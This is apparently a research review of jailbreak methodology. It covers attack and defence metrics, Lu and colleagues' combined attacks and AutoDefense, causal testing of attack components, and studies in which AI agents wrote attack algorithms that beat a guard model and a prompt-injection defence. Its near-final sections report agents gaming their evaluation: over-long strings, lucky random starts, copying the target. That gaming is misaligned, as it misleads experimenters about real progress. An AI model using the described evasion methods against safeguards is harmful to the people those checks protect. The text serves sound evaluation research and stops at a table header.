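Xu and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 of them evaluated attacks only by success rate. Their alternative, Security Cube, has separate measures for attacks, defences and judges.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| **Attacks** | |
| Success | Attack success rate (ASR) |
| Stability | How much results vary when the attack is repeated |
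| Transfer | ASR when prompts made for one model are sent to another, and that rate divided by the original ASR |
| Concentration | Whether success is spread over many models or limited to a few |
| Depth of disruption | Distance between the model's average activations on successful and failed prompts |
| Overhead | Tokens and time used |
| **Defences** | |
| Success | Share of successful attacks prevented |
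| Utility | Change in performance on ordinary tasks |
| Overhead | Extra tokens, time and memory |
| **Judges** | |
| Error | Difference between the judge's ASR and the human one |
| Agreement | Consistency with other labellers, allowing for chance |
| Cost | Tokens per verdict |

In tests of 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using requests from HarmBench, average success rates ranged from 17% on OpenAI's o1-mini to 62% on Mistral-7B. ReNeLLM had the highest average of any attack, at 67%, and PAIR averaged 50%. On Llama-3-8B, ReNeLLM used about 5,700 tokens per request, compared with 74,000 for PAIR.

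The concentration score shows what an average can hide. If αᵢ is the attack's success rate on model i, then

concentration = sum over all models of (αᵢ / sum of all the rates)²

With ten models, the score is 0.10 if an attack does equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. LLM-Adaptive, which uses the model's output probabilities, and CodeAttack have similar average success rates, 58% and 55%. But LLM-Adaptive scores 0.16 because it succeeded more than 90% of the time on six models and at most 5% on the other four, so its average is far from its rate on any one model. CodeAttack's rates were between 28% and 80%, and it scores 0.11. The score has to be read alongside the success rate, since an attack that works 1% of the time on every model would also score 0.10.

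The stability score is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts for each of 12 questions, and most of the scores they report match the standard deviation of ten yes-or-no results, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share that succeed. This is zero both for an attack that always works and for one that never works. ReNeLLM's average of 0.44 is the worst of the 13. A method that makes random changes to the text scores better, at 0.16, but it has the lowest average success rate, so some of its apparent stability is consistent failure.

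Security Cube scores judges on agreement as well as on the difference in overall success rate. This is sensible because a judge's errors can cancel out and leave its overall rate close to the true one, as happened with Lu and colleagues' keyword rule. The best judge in Xu and colleagues' test was a group of model agents that examined each response from several angles, and its overall rate was within 0.34 percentage points of the human one. Llama Guard's rate was off by 8.33 points, but Llama Guard used one eighteenth as many tokens.

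The activation measurements hint at whether the categories correspond to anything inside a model. Successful prompts from different attacks formed separate clusters in an early layer, but by a deep layer they had all moved to a region away from harmless prompts. This is consistent with attacks starting differently but having similar effects later. However, the deep-layer difference might only show that jailbreak prompts concern harmful subjects. The researchers also did not test whether the clusters match their seven types.

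### Do categories predict which defence will work?

Both Yi and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues link kinds of attack to kinds of defence. Zhou and colleagues suggest, for instance, training on more languages and subjects to deal with unfamiliar input. They describe these links as a sketch and did not test them.

Xu and colleagues' defence results allow a rough test of how attacks are grouped, since attacks of the same type should respond similarly to a defence, and sometimes they did. Llama Guard stopped about 95% or more of otherwise successful attempts on both models tested for the two attacks that shuffle or alter text. It stopped at most 31% for the two attacks in which a language model writes the prompts.

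Defences performed much less consistently within the other types of attack. Among the four attacks based on human strategies, Llama Guard's success rate on Mistral ranged from 33% to 96%. Against DrAttack, which splits a request into pieces, circuit breakers stopped 23% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded on Mistral and 97% on Llama. Against CodeAttack, which is in the same category, they worked much better on Mistral than on Llama. Hidden State Guard did poorly against MultiJail but stopped every cipher attack that would otherwise have succeeded, though both attacks exploit what Xu and colleagues call model flaws.

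Hong and colleagues' results for RPO, the optimised safety prompt, fit the categories even less well. RPO cut GPTFuzzer's success rate by 36 points but raised ReNeLLM's by at least 14, although the study classes both as attacks assisted by a language model. Among white-box attacks, RPO also helped against one but made GCG more successful. These figures come from the study's main judge, and whether RPO helped overall depended on the judge used.

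Defences in the same category also vary in their results. Two defences that check outputs reduced the average attack success rate on the API models from 26.5% to 2.7% and 16.5%. The lower rate came from a crude filter that, by default, replaces any answer containing no refusal phrase. This filter also cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 61 points. Its result is very little evidence about output filters in general.

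A category can suggest which defence to try first, but a developer still has to test that defence on the particular attack and model. Most categories in these experiments contained one to five attacks, too few to tell a real pattern from the quirks of individual attacks.

### Similarity and descent

A taxonomy groups methods that are similar in some respect, while a dependency graph has arrows from each method to any method said to improve on it. The two sometimes agree. For example, TAP extends PAIR, and Xu and colleagues put them in the same type. TAP also had a higher average success rate than PAIR in Hong and colleagues' tests on API models (20.5% compared with 10.0%).

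But methods in the same category don't always build on one another. Hong and colleagues give GPTFuzzer and PAIR the same label in their taxonomy, although the two come from different lines of attack. A method can also fall into a different category from the one it builds on. GOAT and X-Teaming extended attacks like PAIR to whole conversations, so they would fit Xu and colleagues' multi-turn type, while PAIR would not.

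ReNeLLM beat PAIR on eight of the ten models that Xu and colleagues tested, but a higher score does not show that a method was built on the one it beat. An arrow from PAIR to ReNeLLM would be wrong for some models even if it meant only that ReNeLLM performs better. On Qwen2.5-Max, PAIR succeeded 47.5% of the time and ReNeLLM never succeeded.

This difference matters when people use taxonomies to describe the state of research. Xu and colleagues place about two thirds of the attacks they list in three of their seven types, and attribute this to those approaches being effective, widely applicable and easy to carry out. Zhou and colleagues point to another possible reason, that researchers often build on influential earlier papers. A category may therefore be large because its methods work well, or because many people modified the same well-known attack, as they did with GCG. The categories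 alone can't show which explanation is right, because they don't record what each new method started from or whether it did better under the same conditions.

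## What does a dependency graph of jailbreak methods show?

In June 2024 Lu and colleagues drew dependency graphs showing which jailbreak attacks and defences improve on others. They then built two attacks and a defence from parts of existing methods, and presented the results as evidence that most research on black-box jailbreaks is stuck. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists only the preprint of their paper. Nobody seems to have published a reply, though several later studies are relevant to the argument.

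### The argument about local optimisation

Lu and colleagues argue that most black-box attacks and defences are stuck in local optima, meaning that no small change improves them even though a very different design would be better. Someone working on a genetic search, for example, may improve how it alters prompts but neglect how it chooses the starting prompts or scores the results. Defences tend to target one kind of prompt, such as requests with gibberish suffixes, and do little against the rest. Lu and colleagues think this contest between attackers and defenders has not made models genuinely more robust.

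They base this on a review that they say covers more than 28 attacks and 12 defences. Their appendix lists 27 different attacks (one appears twice) and 14 defences, and omits AutoDAN, the starting point for one of their own attacks. They excluded encoding attacks from their tests because some models cannot read the encodings. They also excluded attacks transferred from one model to another, because prompts become less effective when transferred. The two attacks they built draw on only eight existing ones.

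### What the arrows record

Their graphs are directed acyclic graphs, so following the arrows never leads back to the same node. Each node represents the improvement that a method introduced. An arrow from A to B means that B strengthens or weakens the jailbreak compared with A, and a label names the step that B changed. The last method on each path has an arrow to the final goal, with a short explanation of why the method should achieve it.

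Lu and colleagues call this causal analysis. They acknowledge that causal analysis normally requires changing one factor while keeping the others the same, but they ran no such comparisons to decide where the arrows should go. For the defences, they "posit" that the method at the head of an arrow is more effective. The arrows therefore record their judgement, which may often be right, that one method improves on another.

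They also left out differences in settings between methods because they considered the effect trivial. However, one such setting, the number of tries, can matter more than the method. To compare attacks fairly, Luo and Han gave all attacks in the same category the same query budget.

If an arrow means that one method is better than another, it should hold across models. In Lu and colleagues' own results, TAP had a higher success rate than PAIR on three models, a lower one on four and the same one on Claude. AutoDAN did better than GPTFuzzer on five models and worse on three. So for both pairs, an arrow in either direction would be wrong for some of the eight models.

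He, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking of the methods in *Fair ASR*. They gave each automated attack up to 100 calls to the target and used the same small attacker model for every attack that needs one. The table compares their averages over five models with Lu and colleagues' averages over eight.

| Attack | He and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 70% | 27% |
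| PAIR | 61% | 24% |
| GPTFuzzer | 44% | 48% |
| AutoDAN | 28% | 50% |

The two studies used different models, requests and judges, so it is unclear which difference reversed the order. A change in the budget, meaning the number of calls allowed, can reverse an order by itself. He and colleagues compared TAP on Llama-3.1-8B with Best-of-N, which keeps trying random changes to the text. TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100, so an arrow between the two would have to change direction as the budget grew.

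### Two attacks built from parts

Lu and colleagues call their two ensembles AutoAttack, a name shared with an unrelated 2020 test for image classifiers. The first ensemble is a genetic search based on AutoDAN. It takes its starting prompts from GPTFuzzer and SMJ, its method of choosing parents from OpenSesame, and its five kinds of rewriting from GPTFuzzer. The second uses an attacker model and is based on Tastle. It adds PAIR's step-by-step reasoning, TAP's early removal of off-topic prompts, and SBJ's use of the target model as its own attacker.

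Lu and colleagues could not build these combinations from the graphs alone, because some components did not work together. OpenSesame's small scoring model could not handle GPTFuzzer's long starting prompts, so they replaced it. Long prompts caused similar problems in the second ensemble. Even when an arrow correctly shows that a component improved the method it was designed for, that component can make another method worse.

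### The genetic ensemble

Lu and colleagues tested both ensembles on eight models with 96 requests that they wrote, four on each of 24 subjects. Some of the requests are poor tests of safety. One asks how domestic violence occurs, which a model could reasonably answer, and two ask how to pollute the environment. The researchers did not report how often each model answered the requests without an attack, so the attack may not have caused some of the apparent successes.

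The genetic ensemble beat both baselines on six of the eight models:

| Target | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | Genetic ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.1% | 54.2% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4 | 51.0% | 77.1% | 65.6% |
| Vicuna | 77.1% | 64.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama-2 | 13.5% | 10.4% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3 | 1.0% | 7.3% | 40.0% |
| Qwen | 88.5% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Mistral | 88.5% | 81.2% | 99.0% |
| Claude | 4.2% | 11.5% | 5.2% |

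The losses to GPTFuzzer on GPT-4 (11 of 96 requests) and Claude (6 of 96) could be due to chance, but the gains on Llama-2 and Llama-3 are far too large to be.

However, the baselines had disadvantages. Lu and colleagues ran AutoDAN on Llama-2 and sent the prompts it produced to the other seven models, although they had excluded transferred attacks elsewhere as unfair. Chouldechova and colleagues say that whether access is direct or transferred is one of the conditions researchers need to specify when they compare success rates. GPTFuzzer ran directly on each model, but it started from three templates picked at random from another collection. The ensemble drew on the templates that GPTFuzzer's developers had released. Lu and colleagues give no query counts for the three attacks, so the ensemble may also have had more tries.

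The judge could also have inflated the results. It is given only the response, and counts any harmful content as a jailbreak even if it doesn't answer the request. A template that gives the model an offensive persona might therefore be scored as a success when the response is abusive but doesn't help with the request. This would affect all three attacks, but it would inflate the scores of the ensemble and GPTFuzzer more than those of methods that don't use such templates.

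The Llama-2 result is the best evidence for the ensemble. AutoDAN attacked Llama-2 directly, so the rise from 13.5% to 63.5% can't be explained by AutoDAN's prompts having to transfer from another model. Something in the ensemble probably helped, but the comparison cannot show which part. A single change, such as the new scoring model, might account for most of the gain, in which case improving that component alone would have worked well.

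### The attacker-model ensemble

The second ensemble beat both baselines, PAIR and TAP, on five models and lost to at least one on the other three. PAIR and TAP always used GPT-3.5 as the attacker. The ensemble was meant to use each target model as its own attacker, but Llama-2, Llama-3 and Claude refused, so Lu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the attacker for those targets. The table is sorted by the gap between the ensemble and the better baseline, in percentage points.

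| Target | Ensemble's attacker | PAIR | TAP | Ensemble | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 28.1% | 30.2% | 80.2% | +50.0 |
| Claude | GPT-4 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 39.6% | +36.5 |
| Llama-2 | GPT-4 | 5.2% | 3.1% | 16.7% | +11.5 |
| Llama-3 | GPT-4 | 40.6% | 39.6% | 52.1% | +11.5 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 20.8% | 36.4% | 45.8% | +9.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.6% | −4.2 |
| Vicuna | Vicuna | 28.1% | 26.0% | 21.9% | −6.2 |
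| Mistral | Mistral | 50.3% | 63.5% | 43.8% | −19.7 |

The ensemble's four largest gains came in the four cases where GPT-4 was the attacker. It led by an average of 27 points in those cases and trailed by an average of 5 in the others. In their discussion of the results, Lu and colleagues mention the losses of 4.2 and 6.2 points but leave out the loss of 19.7 points on Mistral.

Other research makes it plausible that the stronger attacker caused much of the gain. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned attacker models not to refuse, then tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target with PAIR, TAP and two other attacks. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Success fell sharply when the target was more capable than the attacker,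 as GPT-4 was when Lu and colleagues attacked it with PAIR and TAP.

Crescendo, an attack that gradually steers a conversation towards a harmful request, may have been credited with results that were due to its attacker, the model that writes the messages. Its original tests used GPT-4 as the attacker. When Panfilov and colleagues gave all four attacks the same query budget and the same range of attackers, Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and TAP. They attribute its original success to GPT-4.

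GPT-3.5 was also a poor choice of attacker for the baselines. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, compares three attackers with Vicuna as the target. Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna on 78% and GPT-3.5 on only 69%, although GPT-3.5 was the largest of the three. The paper suggests that GPT-3.5's safety training hindered it and that it was worse at keeping to the required format. An attacker's tendency to refuse may therefore matter as well as its ability. GPT-4 also had safety training, so its size alone does not prove that it was the better attacker.

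Only the GPT-3.5 row compares the ensemble with PAIR and TAP using the same attacker. There the ensemble had 14 successes and PAIR had 18, a gap small enough to be chance. The row may also contain a copying error, because the ensemble's rates of jailbreaks, off-topic answers and refusals are all identical to TAP's, and elsewhere in the paper two different defences have identical results on GPT-4.

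The choice of attacker can fairly be counted as part of the ensemble on GPT-4, where the target attacked itself, an approach taken from SBJ. On Claude and the two Llama models, however, Lu and colleagues used a stronger outside model instead. Even on GPT-4, if changing the attacker explains the gain, anyone could have obtained it by making that one change to PAIR. Running PAIR and TAP with GPT-4 as the attacker would have shown whether it does, but Lu and colleagues did not report such a test.

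### The defence graph and AutoDefense

The defence graph separates methods aimed at gibberish suffixes from methods aimed at harmful meaning. Each group has two paths, and Lu and colleagues used only the last method on each path. For suffixes, spell-checking comes after SmoothLLM because it alters the prompt less than SmoothLLM's random characters do. Monte Carlo sampling, which removes random parts of the prompt, comes after erase-and-check because it can handle gibberish in the middle of a sentence. For harmful meaning, the two methods they used are summarising the prompt and analysing the user's intention.

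Lu and colleagues combined these four methods with an output filter and called the result AutoDefense. It shares its name with an unrelated defence in which several model agents examine each answer. A query goes through up to five steps:

1. A language model decides whether the query is an attempted jailbreak. If not, the target answers it directly.
2. A language model sorts suspected jailbreaks by whether they rely on a gibberish suffix or on harmful meaning.
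3. The two methods for that type each rewrite the prompt, and the target answers both versions.
4. A filter replaces harmful content in the answers with a refusal and an explanation.
5. Another model chooses between the two answers, giving priority to the less harmful one.

The first step is meant to spare honest users the effects of the other four. It is also the obvious place to attack, because a jailbreak that the first model classifies as harmless skips every other defence, including the output filter.

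AutoDefense kept the attack success rate below 10% in 15 of the 16 tests against the two ensembles. The table shows the tests against the genetic ensemble, along with the two methods for harmful meaning when each is used alone.

| Target | No defence | Intention analysis | Summarising | AutoDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.7% | 4.2% | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4 | 65.6% | 0% | 29.5% | 2.3% |
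| Vicuna | 99.0% | 83.3% | 15.6% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 | 63.5% | 3.8% | 17.7% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3 | 40.0% | 0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Qwen | 99.0% | 82.3% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Mistral | 99.0% | 49.0% | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| Claude | 5.2% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |

Summarising alone let fewer attacks through than AutoDefense on Qwen and Mistral, but mainly because the models' answers were off topic, 83% of the time for Qwen and 90% for Mistral. With AutoDefense, they refused in at least 85% of cases, which is clearly a better way to respond. It is still odd that AutoDefense let more attacks through, since summarising is one of its own methods. Its first step may have misclassified some attacks as harmless queries. The differences could also be due to chance, because they come to only a few requests.

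The percentages for AutoDefense on these two models also fit totals of 87 and 86 requests instead of 96, and the paper does not explain what happened to the rest. If every missing request was a successful jailbreak, the true rates would be about 21% and 17%.

Intention analysis alone did at least as well as AutoDefense in 7 of the 16 tests, all seven on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude or the two Llama models. For these models, rewriting the prompt once may give most of the protection with far fewer model calls than AutoDefense, which needs about nine for each query it treats as a jailbreak. AutoDefense's advantage was greatest on Vicuna, where intention analysis barely helped.

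### What explains AutoDefense's results?

The single defences had no output filter. On Vicuna, summarising failed against 15.6% of the genetic ensemble's attacks and intention analysis against 83.3%. If these failures were independent, both defences would fail against about 13% of attacks (0.156 × 0.833), and choosing the less harmful answer could not help in those cases. This is only a rough estimate, because the failures may not be independent. AutoDefense failed against only 1.1%, which suggests that its output filter accounts for much of the difference.

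The tests with hand-written attacks support the same conclusion. AutoDefense held the success rate of every group of these attacks to 1.6% or less on every model. Summarising made attacks that used a manipulative system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation) more successful on several models, including GPT-3.5, where the success rate rose from 24.5% to 51.0%, and Llama-3, where it rose from 4.3% to 39.9%. Summarising was robust only against the other group of hand-written attacks, the templates, though Lu and colleagues describe it as robust against hand-written attacks as a whole.

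A final test used GCG suffixes on Llama-2. The percentages are consistent with a set of 28 prompts, all of which worked without a defence. AutoDefense stopped all of them, but so did summarising alone.

The paper does not test the filter and the rewriting separately, for either the attacks or the defence. Doing so would be the simplest way to find out how much the filter contributes. The appendix contains only the list of earlier work, the instructions given to the models, and the 96 requests.

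Lu and colleagues also reported no tests on harmless requests, so they could not measure over-refusal. This is a serious gap because a defence that refused everything would have scored even better in their tables. The filter's instructions also describe the user as malicious, even when the first step has wrongly flagged an honest question about, say, the safe storage of medicines.

The attacks were also too easy to block in one respect, because Lu and colleagues did not adapt either ensemble to AutoDefense. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on 12 other defences show that low attack success rates in such tests are weak evidence of how well a defence would work against an attacker who adapts to it. The low rates are also in doubt because the judge missed about a third of the real jailbreaks in Lu and colleagues' own check.

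### What would a causal test need?

To find out whether a component improves an attack, a researcher can change that component and nothing else:

effect of the component = ASR with the new version − ASR with the old version

Both tests must use the same model, requests, judge, attacker and query budget. The researcher must then repeat the comparison on other models, since an improvement on one may not carry over.

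Testing components one at a time is not enough if they affect each other. In an invented example, a genetic search succeeds on 30% of requests. Longer starting prompts reduce this to 25% because the scoring model wrongly scores the responses they produce. A better scoring model makes no difference by itself, because the old one is already accurate with short prompts. Together, the two changes raise the rate to 60%, but a researcher who tried each one separately would reject both.

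Being caught at a local optimum would look like this, and it resembles the difficulty that Lu and colleagues had with OpenSesame's scoring model. They could have tested for it directly. Their genetic ensemble changes three main parts of AutoDAN: the starting prompts, the scoring and the alterations. Combining the old and new versions of each part gives eight possible attacks, but they tested only AutoDAN itself and the complete ensemble.

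In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) came much closer to a causal test. They divided each of five conversational attacks into the same five components, such as how it writes prompts and how it decides when to retry. Before changing any components, they checked how much the attacks' scores depended on the test conditions. The first column of results below shows success rates on GPT-4o with each attack's usual budget and judge. In the second, every attack had at most ten exchanges with the target, and three judges had to agree on each success.

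| Attack | Usual conditions | Same conditions for all |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo ranked fourth in the published scores but first when the attacks were tested under equal conditions. A dependency graph based on the published scores would therefore have wrongly shown three attacks as improvements on it.

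Zhang and colleagues then replaced Crescendo's components one at a time with those of the other attacks. Changing how it wrote its prompts had the largest effect, reducing its success rate substantially. Changing how it revised failed prompts and when it retried had smaller effects. They kept the best version at each stage before changing the next component, so they did not try every combination and could have missed parts that only work well together. Even so, an attack they assembled from the best parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming beat both on 19 of 21 models.

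Panfilov and colleagues ran a similar experiment on PAIR, changing only the model that scores answers during the attack. A better scoring model helped pick out the best prompt, but the success rate hardly changed when the attack had 25 tries per request. Scoring could still matter in a genetic search, where the scores decide which prompts become parents. A component's effect depends on the rest of the method, so a single arrow in the graph can't describe it.

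A program can also learn a graph from data. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) describes one that links features of prompts to the harmfulness of the answers. This approach depends less on researchers' opinions about which method is better. But the graph connects features of prompts rather than methods, so it cannot show whether TAP improves on PAIR. Data on prompts that people happened to write can also make a correlation look like a cause. The paper's method for strengthening weak prompts partly checks for this, because it deliberately increases the features that the graph identifies as causes.

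### A weak claim and a strong claim

AutoJailbreak makes two claims that need different evidence. The weaker is that testing a model with methods from one framework understates its vulnerability. The stronger is that work within one framework cannot bring real progress.

The paper's results support the weak claim even without the ensembles. On Llama-3, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 7.3% of requests and PAIR on 40.6%. On GPT-3.5 the order was reversed, with 54.2% for GPTFuzzer and 18.8% for PAIR. A developer who tested Llama-3 only with GPTFuzzer, or GPT-3.5 only with PAIR, would badly underestimate the risk. A larger budget for one of the attacks probably does not explain the reversal, since it should have favoured the same attack on both models.

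Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also observed that researchers had studied jailbreak attacks in isolation, with inconsistent settings or few methods for comparison, so they tested 17 attacks on nine models. Their comparison addresses the weak claim without needing dependency graphs or ensembles.

The strong claim has much less support, partly because Lu and colleagues describe the trap both as working within one framework and as improving one component while neglecting the others. Their attacks test only the second idea. One ensemble combines four genetic methods and the other combines four attacker-model methods, so each stays within one framework. If the ensembles' gains are real, researchers can make large improvements without leaving a framework.

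The results are not even clear evidence against improving one component at a time. The attacker-model ensemble did best where it had a different attacker, and the attacker is a single component. Nasr and colleagues deliberately avoided proposing a fundamentally new kind of attack, and found that existing ideas were enough to break most of the defences they tested once they adapted the attacks and gave them enough computing power.

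AutoDefense combines defences against two kinds of prompt. A defence that handles only gibberish suffixes will fail against a role-play prompt, however well its developers tune it. This is a reason to cover both kinds of attack, but it does not show that improving the spell-checking or intention analysis within AutoDefense would be wasted effort.

To establish the strong claim, researchers would have to show that a framework had run out of useful improvements. They would need to change its components, separately and together, until the changes stopped revealing new weaknesses, and then find more weaknesses with a different framework on the same budget. Lu and colleagues compared finished methods, most of them less than a year old, so their results cannot show whether any framework had reached that point.

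## Does combining attack methods find more than refining one?

Lu and colleagues did not tune the older methods before comparing them with their ensembles, so they could not tell how much tuning alone might have improved them. *Claudini*, the 2026 study in which AI agents write attack algorithms, includes tuned methods in its comparison. A tuning program adjusted 25 published methods separately, while an AI agent could take the same methods apart and combine the pieces.

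### What the loss measures

The published methods, such as GCG, search for a short string of tokens that makes a model produce a chosen target. In the main experiment the target was ten tokens picked at random, and the model received only the string. Random targets make this a hard test of search because the model was unlikely to write them on its own.

*Claudini* uses the same loss as GCG, which measures how improbable the target still is. A loss of 0 would mean the model was certain to produce the target. The paper's formula sums the loss over the target's ten tokens, but the reported results look like averages per token. The worst attempts scored about 12, roughly the loss on a single token for a model that guesses evenly among 150,000 tokens.

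Small differences in loss matter because the model has to produce every token of the target correctly. A loss of 1.41 corresponds to a typical probability of 24% per token and less than one in a million for the whole target. At a loss of 0.12, those probabilities are 89% and about 30%. Measuring loss doesn't require a judge, so judges' errors can't distort it, but a low loss on random targets shows only that an algorithm searches well.

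### Tuning methods and rewriting them

The tuning program, Optuna, searches for the best numerical settings of a method without changing how the method works. It ran 100 trials on each of the 25 methods and reached a best loss of 1.41. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had the code and results of 33 methods. It wrote a new algorithm, tested it, read the result and tried again. It beat Optuna's best loss by its sixth experiment and later lowered the loss to 0.12.

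The researchers also ran three other agents. The table compares the agents' best algorithms with the strongest published method. It uses a loss of 1.70 for the tuned version of that method, although *Claudini* elsewhere gives 1.41 for the best tuning trial.

| Algorithm | Loss on development targets | Loss on new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest published method, original settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
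| The same method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1's best | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5.5's best | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Kimi K2.6's best | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Opus 4.6's best | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The GPT-5.5 row leaves out a version that scored 0.09 by copying the target into its starting string, a shortcut the researchers told the agent to stop using.

Tuning alone more than halved the loss of the strongest published method, so refinement was useful. GLM-5.1 was also free to combine methods but did slightly worse than the tuning program, so the benefit of that freedom evidently depended on how well an agent used it.

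The comparison between Opus and Optuna also doesn't isolate the effect of combining methods. Opus both merged and tuned its algorithms, and it could read the code and work out why an attempt had failed. The researchers moved Opus between three target models to encourage general improvements, while Optuna worked on only one. A cleaner test would let the same agent tune a method but not merge it with others.

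A second experiment came closer to this by taking the library away. Given only GCG, Opus reached a loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the whole library. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 6.03 and 1.06. However, the agents with the library also started from the strongest published method instead of GCG, which may explain part of their advantage. Opus also went beyond GCG, using its internet access to find the published Probe Sampling method and downloading a second model to use it. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings and made little progress.

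### Results against real safeguards

The researchers also had Opus develop attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open guard model from OpenAI. An attack succeeded if the guard classed a harmful request as safe, which an attacker would need before attacking the model behind it. Opus developed its algorithms on one request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about weapons. The best algorithms from two separate runs succeeded on 30 and 32 of the 40. The best published method succeeded on 19, although it had reached a lower loss on the development request.

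The algorithms from the random-target experiment also worked for prompt injection. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks, the best algorithms from Opus and Kimi succeeded in 100% of 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best tuned method. The agents had never used that model or task during development, so they are unlikely to have found only tricks specific to the random-target test.

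### What the agents actually changed

*Claudini* traces which earlier methods each new algorithm drew on. The agents mostly merged ideas from two or more published methods and then tuned the result. Versions that changed only the settings outnumbered all the others.

Merging methods often failed. Opus's first version combined ideas from several methods and had a loss of 5.24, worse than the strongest published method without any tuning, and Opus abandoned it. Opus later merged two of its own designs, one with a loss of 0.54 and the other with a much worse 9.11, and this merger began the line that led to the best algorithm.

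This is an example of the difficulty with testing components one at a time. A researcher who judged the weaker design by its own score would have discarded it, although part of it seems to have been useful in combination. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Opus tried 46 variations of the merged algorithm's settings and only seven of its stronger parent's. Some of the improvement from 0.54 to 0.12 probably came from the extra tuning.

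New ideas were rare and mainly concerned how to rescue a search that had stopped improving, for instance by disturbing it at random. On random targets, the versions built around such ideas reached losses of 0.37 and 0.90, which did not beat the best merged algorithm. Against the guard model, the run that used such an idea beat the run that did not by only two requests out of 40. That idea, iterated local search, was new only to this kind of attack, and *Claudini* cites a 2003 handbook chapter for it.

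In one of the guard-model runs, Opus eventually ran out of legitimate improvements and began to exploit the scoring by using longer strings than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random starting points. The loss on the development request fell sharply, but success on the other requests did not improve, so an experimenter who looked only at the development loss would have mistaken this for progress.

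### One framework or several?

These results support Lu and colleagues' criticism of narrow tuning. When each method was tuned separately, the loss eventually stopped improving. A capable agent reached a lower loss within six experiments, mostly by using ideas other researchers had already published.

Every algorithm in the experiment searched for a string of tokens that lowers the same kind of loss, and none used an attacker model to write and revise prompts as PAIR does. If this whole family counts as one framework, the agents made large gains within it. On a narrower definition, they moved between frameworks. Opus began with GCG's approach of swapping one token for another, but its best algorithm came from a branch of the library that gives candidate tokens continuous weights during the search.

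Opus and Kimi independently arrived at the same central idea, which the researchers suspect is a local optimum. If so, being free to combine methods improved the agents' results but didn't stop them from getting stuck. But both agents had the same library, starting method and loss to reduce, so their agreement may reflect the set-up. In the guard-model runs, Opus found two very different algorithms that worked about equally well. The researchers also point out that their agents had to run a complete attack to test any idea, whereas a person could examine part of one. They regard these results, which lacked new ideas, as a lower limit on what such agents can do.

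### Searching over combinations of prompt techniques

In *H4RM3L*, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) combined the tricks in a prompt rather than the parts of a search algorithm. This built on the finding by Wei and colleagues that combined tricks do better than single ones. They wrote a small programming language in which each reusable part transforms a piece of text, for example by encoding it or placing it in a template. An attack is a program that applies several parts in order.

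A language model was shown 15 example programs and asked for 20 more. Each valid proposal was tested on five harmful requests, and those with above-average success joined the pool of examples for later rounds. Choosing examples by their success rate, or by the success rate of the programs they had inspired, worked better than choosing them at random.

The search produced 15,891 attacks against six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. Of these, 2,656 had an estimated success rate of at least 40%. These estimates are very rough because each used only five requests, so two successes were enough to reach 40%. An attack with a true rate of 20% would reach 40% by luck about 26% of the time, so the 2,656 probably include many weaker attacks. The judge, based on GPT-4, was also unreliable. In a check on 122 responses, 28% of those it marked as harmful were not harmful according to human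 labels.

Doumbouya and colleagues then compared 60 of the best new attacks with 22 existing ones that had served as the first examples. The new attacks were more successful, and several had success rates above 90% on their intended target. The comparison favours them, because the search had selected them from thousands of candidates to work on a particular model, while the older attacks were fixed. The best attacks on one model were rarely as effective on the others.

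The quality of the parts mattered as well as the freedom to combine them. In one test, the researchers replaced their specialised parts with two general ones that could express any text transformation. The language model could still have written the same attacks, but the ones it found were much less successful. *Claudini*'s agents had similar difficulty without their library. In both cases, much of what looks like automated invention depended on useful parts that people had already identified.

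The six models are now old, so the 2024 success rates are of little use for judging current ones. The approach remains useful, and in 2026 FAR.AI used a similar one to compare leading models.

### Random combinations and expert ones

FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 parts (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Each attack has one of 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request. The other parts add context such as a persona, change the form of the text, or send a fixed follow-up message. Most parts come from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The team adapted them because providers tend to block the exact wording of well-known prompts.

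The parts allow more than 100 million valid combinations. One experienced tester assembled the 500 expert attacks from parts that had worked well before. The team spread these and the 1,000 random attacks evenly over the 23 core strategies, so the tester could not just repeat the best strategy.

The team tested each attack separately in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. It first tried eight requests per domain. If an attack succeeded on at least half, the team tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again succeeded on at least half, on the full set of 72. The team applied the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak to this full set.

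| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Total |
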